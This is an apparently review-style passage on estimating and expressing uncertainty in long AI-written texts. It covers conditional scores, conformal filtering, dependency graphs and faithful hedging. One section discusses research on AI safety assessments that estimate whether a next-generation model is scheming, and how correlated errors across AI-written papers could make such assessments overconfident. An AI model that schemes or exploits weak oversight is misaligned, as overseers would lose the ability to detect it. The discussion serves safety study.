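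True premises don't guarantee claim 5, and false ones don't rule it out. Suppose claim 5 has a probability of 0.9 if all three premises are true and 0.3 otherwise. Then

P(claim 5) = 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.74

Using the limits of 0.70 and 0.85 in place of 0.73 puts the probability of claim 5 between 0.72 and 0.81. The 0.3, which is the probability of claim 5 if a premise fails, adds more uncertainty than the dependence between the premises. If a reader has no idea what it should be, it could be anything from 0 to 1, and claim 5 could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.93. Using one figure for every way the premises could fail is also crude, since the method might still work well in one family if only claim 3 is false.

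The calculation also shows which premise to check first. If a reader confirms claim 4, the probability of claim 5 rises from 0.74 to about 0.81. Confirming claim 1 raises it only to 0.76. A reader who relied on an average over all the claims would check the citation first because it has the lowest score, even though it matters least.

### Confidence in a claim alone and given its premises

Claim 5 now has two defensible scores. Its confidence is 0.9 assuming its premises are true, and 0.74 when doubts about the premises are included. Readers who see "90%" beside the conclusion will probably assume it includes those doubts and trust the conclusion too much.

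Mixing the two kinds of score can also make the combined score too low. The chance that the premises and claim 5 are all true is 0.73 × 0.9, or about 0.66. Multiplying the premises' score by claim 5's stand-alone score gives 0.53, because it counts the doubts about the premises twice.

Conditional scores have one big advantage. If each score assumes that the claims before it are true, their product is exactly the joint probability, with no assumption of independence:

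P(c₁, …, cₙ) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

If claim 1 is true, the marking script probably has no serious bug, so the probability of claim 3 might be 0.94 instead of 0.90. If claim 4 does not depend on either claim, the joint probability of all three becomes 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.85, or about 0.76.

Few scoring methods are explicit about whether their scores are stand-alone or conditional. The probe that Han and colleagues apply to isolated claims gives a stand-alone score. Resampling a whole text also gives something closer to a stand-alone score, because the new samples may start from different premises. Giving the model the evidence and asking whether a claim follows produces a score that is conditional on that evidence. A percentage that a model attaches to each sentence as it writes could be either kind, and the kind may well change from one sentence to the next. Multiplying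 these scores or comparing them between methods makes sense only after establishing which kind they are.

The simplest remedy is to put the condition in the question: "Assume that claims 1, 3 and 4 are true. How likely is claim 5?" An evaluator can then ask for the stand-alone score and compare it with the calculated 0.74. If the model gives 0.9 both times, its scores are inconsistent. The studies described so far did not test whether models answer conditional questions well.

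### Filtering a text with a statistical guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid multiplying scores. They remove low-scoring claims from a text until everything that remains is correct with a probability the user chooses. They set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases whose truth is known to give any scoring method a guaranteed error rate.

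Suppose people have checked nine earlier answers, and the user wants an 80% chance that a filtered answer contains no errors. For each of the nine, the evaluator notes the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim, because the cut-off has to reach that score to remove every error. Sorted, these scores might be

0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90

The threshold is the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of checked answers, α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the eighth value, 0.60, so the filter keeps only claims that score above it.

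This works if the new answer comes from the same source as the nine. The score of its highest-scoring wrong claim is then equally likely to fall in any of ten positions among the nine sorted values, and the filter removes that claim in eight of them. In general, the chance of an error-free text is at least 1 − α and, with this way of filtering, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee covers all the remaining claims together, which is what an argument needs and an average can't provide. It also holds even if errors cluster, because each checked text counts as one case however many errors it has. But it depends on several assumptions:

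- The checked texts and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Calibrating on biographies and then filtering research papers breaks this.
- Somebody must be able to judge each claim as supported or not.
- Rewriting the remaining claims as continuous text must not add or remove any.

The guarantee also holds only on average across texts, so an overall rate of 80% could come from easy texts that are nearly always right and hard ones that are usually wrong.

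Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five fresh answers. Filtering raised the share of error-free biographies from about a quarter to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of error-free answers from roughly 75% to roughly 90%. With so few checked texts, the share of error-free answers after filtering varied between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

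Mohri and Hashimoto labeled subjective claims as correct, so a filter calibrated on such labels could let through a research paper's interpretations without anyone having tested them.

### Keeping claims together with their premises

Filtering claims one by one can also damage an argument. Suppose the filter keeps every claim in the example that scores at least 0.87, using the conditional score of 0.9 for claim 5. It keeps claims 1, 3 and 5 but removes claim 4, the doubtful premise that a reader most needed to see. The paragraph then moves straight from the measurements to the conclusion.

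Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics. In a word problem about the cost of a course of physical therapy, the filter kept the number of sessions and the total of $3,000 but dropped the calculation of the price per session. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the calculation.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim in a sequence to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" can be kept only if "p² = 2q²" is kept too.

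The method has a model draw a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. For each possible cut-off, the filter removes the claims that score below it, then removes any claim that has lost one of its premises. In the sycophancy example, dropping claim 4 would also remove claims 5 and 6. The conformal calculation is the same as before, except that a checked text passes only if the remaining claims are coherent.

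The minimum success rate holds even if the graphs are inaccurate, provided that people judge the filtered texts directly. An inaccurate graph then leads to more deletions but not more errors. Because judging every possible filtered version takes a lot of work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labels that take less effort. Annotators decided whether each claim would be true if all its premises in the graph were true, which is a conditional judgment in the sense above. These labels depend on the graph, so if it lacks an arrow, the filter can keep a claim without its premise and nobody will notice. On the mathematics problems, cut-offs set with these labels still met their targets when people judged the filtered texts directly.

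#### Results

On GPT-4's solutions to 50 competition mathematics problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The claim-by-claim filter missed its targets for coherent factuality. GPT-4's error rate on the problems was 28% without help. When it had to complete a solution from the filtered claims, the rate fell to 11% with coherent filtering and 17% with claim-by-claim filtering, both at a target of 90%.

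All of the first ten graphs GPT-4o drew met the method's requirements, compared with only four of the first ten by Llama 3.1 70B. But GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions containing many claims, which is a concern for ten-page reports, although current models may well do better. For biographies it produced nonsensical graphs, some with circular dependencies, because the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another.

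*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to physics questions, but it gives two different accuracy figures for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, so its results need confirmation.

#### Why research arguments fit less well

The method assumes that if a claim follows from some premises, it still follows after more true claims are added. This is reasonable in mathematics but can fail in research. For example, adding the true claim that half of the test questions also appear in the training examples would badly weaken the case for claim 5, even though all the measurements would still be true.

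Research conclusions also rarely follow with certainty from their premises. Claim 5 has a probability of 0.9 given its premises, so an annotator who must judge whether it follows, yes or no, has to decide if 0.9 is high enough. The graph also has no natural way to represent support that a claim doesn't need. It can either treat the citation as a needed premise or leave out the link, and both are wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note a similar gap for a claim that follows from either of two others.

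One option in their scoring needs particular care in research because it moves each claim's score halfway towards the median score of the claims that rely on it. If claims 5 and 6 both scored 0.90, claim 4 would rise from 0.85 to 0.875 and pass the cut-off of 0.87. The model's confidence in the conclusion would then count as evidence for the weakest premise, although the premise is meant to support the conclusion. The option worked well at strict targets in their mathematics tests, where a wrong step often leads to later steps that vary between samples.

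### Passing doubt from earlier claims to later ones

In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) carry uncertainty about earlier claims over to later ones. They do this because resampling has a weakness when a false premise early in a text makes the later claims wrong in a consistent way. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for a biography of Rory Byrne, who designs racing cars. The model described an Irish architect with a firm, a tower and two awards, and three of five samples said he was an architect. When they asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

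IUQ uses such separate answers to give each claim a faithfulness score:

F(cᵢ) = 1 − (average share of contradiction between the fresh answers and claims c₁ to cᵢ)

Here "faithfulness" means that the text matches what the model answers when it no longer has access to the text, whether or not the text is true. For the claim that Byrne is an architect, the model rated the three answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory, so F is about 0.17.

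Each claim then gets a weight that includes the unfaithfulness of the claims before it:

W(cᵢ) = Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ (1 − F(cⱼ)) e^(−λ(i − j))

The constant λ sets how quickly the influence fades. The first three claims about Byrne had faithfulness scores of 0.17, 0.40 and 0.58. If the influence halves with each claim, the third gets a weight of 0.42 + 0.60/2 + 0.83/4, or about 0.93. Most of this comes from the earlier claims.

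In the last step, the published formula multiplies W by the share of samples that support the claim, so more agreement between samples would mean more uncertainty. This contradicts how Fan and colleagues interpret their own example, so the formula should presumably use the share of samples that do not support the claim.

IUQ had an average AUROC over six models of 0.86 on 50 biographies and 0.74 on 50 prompts about other topics, compared with 0.83 and 0.72 for plain agreement. When Fan and colleagues tested four models without the step that passes doubt from earlier claims to later ones, average AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on both sets, so most of the improvement came from questioning the model separately. IUQ also used about 47% more tokens than a graph method.

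There is better evidence that order matters. Comparing the fresh answers with later claims instead of earlier ones lowered AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the idea that models invent details to match what they have already written.

In a research argument, the distance between two claims in the text is a poor guide to whether one depends on the other. A premise on page one may support a conclusion on page ten, but if its influence halves with each claim that follows, less than a thousandth is left after ten claims. An irrelevant remark in the sentence before the conclusion would count for far more. Using a dependency graph to pass doubt from each claim to the claims that depend on it should suit arguments better, though Fan and colleagues did not try this, and an error in the graph would affect the scores.

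### When many papers share an error

The same problem arises when people combine whole papers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe. Like Redwood Research, they leave aside the possibility that these agents are scheming.

The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, given all the evidence. Since nobody can safely test this by releasing the model and watching for harm, the assessment has to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and measurements of hidden states. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly overconfident even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, because the papers' errors are correlated. In their example,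 ten papers all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, so if the theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong in the same direction.

Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of correlation. The agents share weights, training data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases, so they tend to miss the same mistakes. The papers share assumptions and techniques, regardless of who writes them. All of this affects human research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because copies of one model are more alike than human researchers are and can produce far more papers for people to combine. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice, which makes human review less of an independent check.

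A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and each paper reports no sign of it. If the papers' shared theory is right, a paper reports no sign 90% of the time for a safe model and 45% for a scheming one. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests can't distinguish the two and a paper reports no sign 90% of the time for either.

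| Papers that find no sign of scheming | Chance of scheming if treated as independent | Chance of scheming with the shared theory included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

(All the figures are invented.)

Both columns use the same correct estimate of how much evidence a single paper provides. After ten papers, treating them as independent understates the risk by a factor of nearly forty. More papers of the same kind can't bring the true risk below 2.4%, because none of them tests the theory.

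Shared errors therefore have opposite effects in different parts of an argument. They make it more likely that all the premises a conclusion needs are true together, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives too low a result. But they weaken separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, so multiplying as if the pieces were independent overstates confidence in it. A real safety assessment contains both, so no single correction works for all of it.

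Checking claims in pairs is not enough, because a group of claims can be dependent even when every pair is independent. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two differ" each have probability 0.5, and any two of them are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.125, but the probability that all three claims are true is 0, because two coins that are both heads don't differ.

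### How strong the argument is

Human science has always had shared errors and has still progressed. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and give the example of the luminiferous aether, which most nineteenth-century physicists believed in until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But they argue that physics could be wrong for decades without serious harm, while an overconfident safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is strongest for errors that appear only in very capable models, because researchers can still catch others by testing their methods on weaker models first.

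A second reply is that the argument doesn't show how large the correlations are, because it rests on reasoning and examples, not on measurements of AI-written papers. In the calculation above, lowering the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% cuts the risk after ten papers from 2.5% to about 0.3%. Treating the papers as independent would still understate that risk about tenfold.

Bowkis and colleagues also discuss partial remedies. An assessment could rely on a few key papers, which would make the dependence easier to work out, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them, probably an AI agent. Agents could instead condense the whole literature into a few new papers, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could check the new papers more easily, but if the original conclusions share an error, a condensed version that repeats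 it will still score well.

Another option is a Bayesian belief network, a graph that records how the probability of each claim depends on others. In the example, the network would include the shared theory as a separate claim with its own score. The second column of the table avoids the mistake in this way. Writing out unstated premises such as claim 4 helps for the same reason. This approach works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some to remain unknown.

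Using models from several developers, as suggested for resampling, would reduce the dependence caused by shared weights but not by common research methods. Conformal filtering needs no model of the dependence, but it doesn't solve the problem either. It would require many earlier safety assessments whose truth is known, and assessments of weaker models may not be exchangeable with one of a much more capable model.

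Existing schemes for supervising AI on hard tasks mostly split a question into easier parts. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue and a person judges one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these schemes have no satisfactory way to combine the answers to the parts when each answer is a probability and the answers are correlated. They suggest measuring how well AI agents can do this by testing their predictions of sets of correlated events.

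## Telling the reader, in numbers and in words

Confidence scores only help if they reach the reader. A model can print a number beside each statement or use words such as "probably" and "may". Numbers are more precise, and a program can sort them, but a page with forty percentages is tiring to read. Words are easier to read, but the reader may take "probably" to mean a higher or lower probability than the model's internal confidence.

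### Training a model to score its sentences

Small models rate their own claims poorly when simply prompted for a number. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. They chose sentences instead of atomic claims to avoid having to split the answer into claims.

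The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward tells it which were better. A checker model compares each sentence with web evidence and gives it a factuality fᵢ between 0 and 1. If cᵢ is the model's own score, rescaled to the same range, the reward for an answer with n sentences is

r = λ · (1/n) Σ [1 + (fᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)) / R]

where λ and R are constants that set the scale. For a sentence that is completely wrong (fᵢ = 0), the part with the logarithms is −0.11 at a confidence of 0.1, −0.69 at 0.5 and −2.30 at 0.9. A confident error therefore costs far more than an admission of doubt. For a sentence with a factuality of 0.6, the same part is highest when the confidence is also 0.6.

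A factuality of 0.6 can mean that part of the sentence is wrong, which is a drawback of scoring whole sentences. The last sentence of the sycophancy paragraph, for example, would get one score for both the interpretation (claim 5) and the recommendation (claim 6).

Zhang and colleagues compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from those with above-average rewards. In DPO, it learns to prefer an answer with the checker's scores over the same sentences with random wrong scores.

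The training topics were things that people had asked chatbots about. The tests used other topics from the same collection, biographies, and a mixed set that includes cities, films and companies. These are the results for Llama when it scored a fixed text sentence by sentence:

| Method | Calibration error: chatbot topics | Biographies | Mixed set | Rank correlation: chatbot topics | Biographies | Mixed set |
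|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| LUQ (agreement across samples) | 21.5% | 29.5% | 23.2% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Imitating scored examples | 15.2% | 25.8% | 25.9% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 2.5% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 5.0% | 7.3% | 1.7% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

(Rank correlation is 1 if confidence puts the sentences in the same order as factuality, and 0 if the two are unrelated.)

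Nearly all of LoVeC's gain over LUQ is in calibration, and the ranking hardly improves. Its main practical advantage is speed, since it needs no extra samples and ran about 20 times faster. Combining its scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about another 0.05, so the samples still contain information that the written scores lack. Like method C in the table of ten claims, the untrained model had a low calibration error on the chatbot topics, but its scores were almost no help in identifying which sentences were wrong.

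Zhang and colleagues also had the models write and score in one pass and got similar results. For research, scoring a fixed text is more useful because a reviewer can apply it to a finished report. It also keeps scoring separate from writing, as Miao and Ungar's experiments with stated confidence suggested.

### Training a model to score its claims

*Think Through Uncertainty* uses a method called CURE to train models to score their confidence in each atomic claim. The model first reasons about which parts of its knowledge are uncertain, then lists its claims with a confidence score for each. Claims that score below a chosen threshold are removed, and the model writes its answer from the rest, with the scores attached.

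Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidences. Claims that a web search supports get a confidence above 0.8, those with inconclusive results get about 0.5, and unsupported claims get close to 0. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.

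The second stage deals with calibration. It uses pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different confidences, much like LoVeC's DPO version.

The third stage improves accuracy. Its reward is Σ(zₖ − 0.6), where zₖ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one. A correct claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. This reward affects only the words of the claims, not the confidence numbers, so it can't directly train the model to write higher numbers.

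The stages are separate because a single reward for accuracy and calibration didn't work well. As the model became more accurate, it could easily earn the reward by giving high confidence to everything, and about 95% of its confidences ended up above 0.9. The best AUROC on FactBench, a set of varied user requests, was 0.62 with joint training, compared with 0.67 for the separate stages.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares CURE's accuracy with that of L2RF, an earlier method that rewards factual answers but gives no confidence scores. It also compares CURE's AUROC with that of scores from the original model's token probabilities.

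| Test | Correct claims, L2RF | Correct claims, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact (questions on many topics) | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On biographies, CURE made the model much more accurate but no better at separating its correct claims from its wrong ones, and calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19. *Think Through Uncertainty* attributes the original model's good results to uniformly low confidence, which suits a model that is usually wrong. Low confidence could explain the original model's lower calibration error but not its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. With another model, Qwen3 4B, CURE improved AUROC on all three sets, including from 0.51 to 0.67 on biographies.

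LoVeC and CURE therefore work beyond biographies, but only on facts that a search can check. CURE also trains the model to list only objective claims that people can verify independently, so it would probably leave out claims 5 and 6. Using either method to train a model on research arguments would require a large set of interpretations that experts had judged.

### Two standards for hedges

A hedge can be judged by its effect on readers or by how well it matches the model's confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues call a text linguistically calibrated if it lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts, so that what they are 70% sure of after reading is true about 70% of the time. Yona and colleagues (2024) call hedging faithful if its strength matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true.

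Faithful hedging and linguistic calibration can conflict. Suppose we ask a model about each of 100 claims several times, and its answer on each claim never changes, but only 80 of the claims are correct. Faithful hedging would present all 100 as certain, which would make readers overconfident. A linguistically calibrated text would express about 80% confidence in each, which understates the model's internal confidence.

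A text can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose the model's internal confidence is 0.9 for half of its claims and 0.3 for the other half, and 60% of them all are correct. If it writes "likely" before every claim, readers will have about the right level of trust overall, but they won't know which half the model doubted. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) similarly objects that calibration ties hedges to error rates over many answers and not to the model's uncertainty about a particular one.

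Linguistic calibration and faithful hedging agree when the model's internal confidence is well calibrated. When it isn't, readers who have to act on a report need linguistic calibration. But faithful hedging has a practical advantage for research, because researchers can train and test it without knowing which claims are true. For example, they can measure how much a model's answers agree about claim 5 long before anyone establishes whether the fine-tuning removes the tendency. However, faithful hedging doesn't correct the model's confident errors.

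### Measuring faithful hedging

Yona and colleagues' measure takes the assertions A₁ to A_N in a response and computes

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

Here dec is decisiveness, meaning how certain the wording sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, and conf is internal confidence. A language model usually judges decisiveness, and confidence is estimated from how much fresh answers agree.

The last sentence of the sycophancy paragraph makes two assertions: "the method probably removes the tendency rather than hiding it, and is ready to use on the next model". A judge might give "probably" a decisiveness of 0.65 and the unhedged recommendation 1. Of the five invented write-ups used earlier to illustrate resampling, two supported the first assertion, one contradicted it and two didn't address it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, count an answer that doesn't address an assertion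 as half in support, which gives a confidence of 0.60. If the confidence in the recommendation is 0.50, then

F = 1 − (|0.65 − 0.60| + |1 − 0.50|)/2 = 1 − 0.55/2 ≈ 0.73

Almost all of the loss comes from the recommendation. If the sentence read "the method may be ready", with a decisiveness of 0.50, F would be about 0.98.

The result depends on how the measure treats silent answers. Eikema and colleagues count every answer that doesn't contradict the assertion as support, which raises the confidence from 0.60 to 0.80. Counting only the answers that clearly support it lowers the figure to 0.40. They also use a table, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases, to turn confidence into words:

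| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| up to 0.10 | impossible |
| 0.10–0.20 | almost impossible |
| 0.20–0.30 | unlikely |
| 0.30–0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40–0.55 | possible |
| 0.55–0.70 | likely |
| 0.70–0.80 | quite likely |
| 0.80–0.90 | very likely |
| above 0.90 | certain |

(A value on a boundary belongs to the lower band.)

The same five write-ups could therefore justify calling claim 5 "somewhat doubtful", "likely" or "quite likely". Anyone who reports that a model hedges faithfully should also report how they counted the silent answers.

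Averaging can also hide a poorly hedged claim. If eight perfectly hedged assertions surrounded the sentence above, F would rise from 0.73 to about 0.95, even though the text would still recommend the method without expressing doubt. For an argument, it makes sense to report the largest gap as well, or the gap for each needed premise and for the conclusion.

Researchers compare models using a version called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), which sorts responses into ten bands by internal confidence, averages F within each band and then averages the band scores. If F were simply averaged over all responses, a model that was nearly always sure of its answers would get a high score for never hedging. When every band contains responses, a model that never hedges gets a cMFG of about 0.5, the same as one that hedges at random.

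### How faithfully models hedge without training

Liu and colleagues measured cMFG for 16 models on ten sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics. Most called for a single answer, and the models could write at most 250 tokens. With no instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often used no hedges, even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Simple instructions to express uncertainty helped, but no model averaged more than 0.62, even with the best instruction for each set.

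MetaFaith, an improved prompt, tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a simple instruction and 0.75 with MetaFaith. A prompt with only the example hedges reached 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from the examples. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

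The study also has evidence that the two standards conflict in practice. When two methods designed to match confidence with accuracy were added to a prompt that asks for hedges, cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, did much less harm, improving cMFG in eight of 16 cases and lowering it in five.

The very low scores call for caution, because cMFG can be misleading when a model's internal confidence covers only a narrow range. If a model never hedges and its confidence is always near zero, only the lowest band contains responses, and the model scores close to 0 instead of 0.5. The judge that rated decisiveness is also imperfect. Its ratings of 800 texts of different lengths had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

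### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. Readers could then learn how much confidence the word signals, as they do with a colleague who says "fairly sure" only when certain. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it.

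Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the confidence behind new uses of the same hedge with a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A reader who learned from a model's trivia answers how much confidence "likely" indicates could therefore misjudge the model's confidence by a wide margin when reading its mathematics.

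The models also used different hedges for similar levels of confidence, even though their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence levels was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean. With a mean of 0.70, for example, 20% is a standard deviation of 0.14, so the averages for "possibly" and "very likely" would be close together.

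Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly preserve the distinction between hedging and not hedging from one task to another, but they are much less consistent in how they order the hedges themselves. When unhedged sentences are counted as a kind of hedge, the rank correlation between tasks is 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without those sentences, it falls to 0.27 and 0.39, respectively.

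Larger models within a family used hedges more consistently, but their confidence differed even less from one hedge to another. MetaFaith's prompt also reduced this difference in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13%.

The models gave short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, and Liu and Cohan leave complex reasoning and other long texts for later work. For now, it seems unwise to infer much from a model's choice between "may" and "probably" in a research report, unless its developers have trained it to use such words consistently or a separate step has chosen them based on scores.

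### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Eikema and colleagues propose Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and estimated the confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it. Another model then added the matching hedge from the table above. Fine-tuning on these hedged answers teaches the model to hedge without first sampling several answers, and no one has to label any answer as true or false.

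On trivia questions, this raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B, a small open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. The original model scored only 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty. Scores also improved on two other question sets, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training the model to predict a number instead of choosing a hedge gave slightly better scores, 0.78 to 0.81 on the three sets. At least 98% of the training answers contained a single assertion, and Eikema and colleagues say longer texts will need careful choices about how to split and hedge them.

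Some of the hedges would also mislead readers. When the trained model was unsure who had directed the film *Two of Us*, it wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". The measure counts this as faithful because few samples agreed on Elsley. But a reader will take it as evidence against Elsley, though he was the model's best guess, held with low confidence. About a third of the model's answers to the trivia questions used "impossible" in this way. In a research report, a low-confidence guess about why an experiment failed would look like a finding that rules the explanation out. Writing "Our best guess is X, but we have little confidence in it" avoids the problem.

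In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to write a faithful confidence score for each sentence. A second model then converts the scores into hedges that suit the text and its audience. If the audience changes, only the conversion needs repeating.

The reward in the first step covers faithfulness, accuracy, calibration and format. The new part is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. Suppose an answer has four sentences and the scores for two of them are close to the model's internal confidence, so the true figure is 0.5. If the model predicts 0.9, its self-assessment gets

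Z = 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84

When an answer's faithfulness is above average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by 1 + Z. Here the multiplier is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. The model therefore learns slightly more from answers that it also judged accurately.

The table shows average faithfulness on ten sets of questions, after training on just one of them. The scores use a revised form of cMFG meant to work better when confidence falls in a narrow range.

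| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so neither general capability nor a good prompt guarantees faithful hedging. Turning the numbers into words lost almost nothing. The benefit of the self-assessment is less certain, because it was large for Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, but only 0.07 for Llama.

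The original Llama model's scores, in the first row, may also not be comparable with the others, because all ten are identical to those that Liu, Yona and colleagues reported in 2025 with the older measure and their best simple prompts. The comparisons with the other training methods don't depend on that row.

The ten sets include mathematics problems that require written reasoning, so the tests go somewhat beyond one-line answers. None involves a long argument whose conclusion rests on earlier claims. The same two researchers, Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan, also worked on MetaFaith and the study of stable meanings. Much of the recent evidence therefore comes from one group using similar measures, although Eikema and colleagues support the group's main finding that models hedge unfaithfully without training.

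### What readers take from a hedge

Any table that turns numbers into words relies on readers interpreting the words in similar ways. Earlier work had used a dataset of human ratings for 18 hedging phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range. The researchers asked GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer trivia questions at five levels of certainty. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences and had five people rate how confident each one sounded, from 0 to 100.

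Tao and colleagues used these ratings to train a small model that converts a hedged sentence into a number. On new sentences, its mean squared error was about 51, or a typical error of about 7 points. Asking GPT-5 for the number directly gave a typical error of about 14 points. The small model also runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. A reviewer could use it to find sentences in a report that sound much more certain than their scores justify.

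Readers probably disagree more than these figures suggest. For each level of certainty, Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by their most reliable raters. This removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Some of the removed ratings were careless, but others may have come from people who read a phrase differently. The final test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Only 64 of these express high confidence, so the test provides little evidence about phrases such as "almost certainly", which matter a great deal in a research conclusion.

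Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with stated numbers as predictors of whether short answers were correct. These are the results for GPT-5-mini when they told it to hedge if uncertain, or to state a number:

| Question set | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, numbers | Calibration error, hedges | Calibration error, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| NQ-Open | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
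| PopQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

On two of the three sets, numbers ranked the answers better but hedges were better calibrated. This favours numbers for deciding what to check first. It doesn't show that hedges are better for deciding how far to trust a claim, since a calibration error above 0.2 is large in either case.

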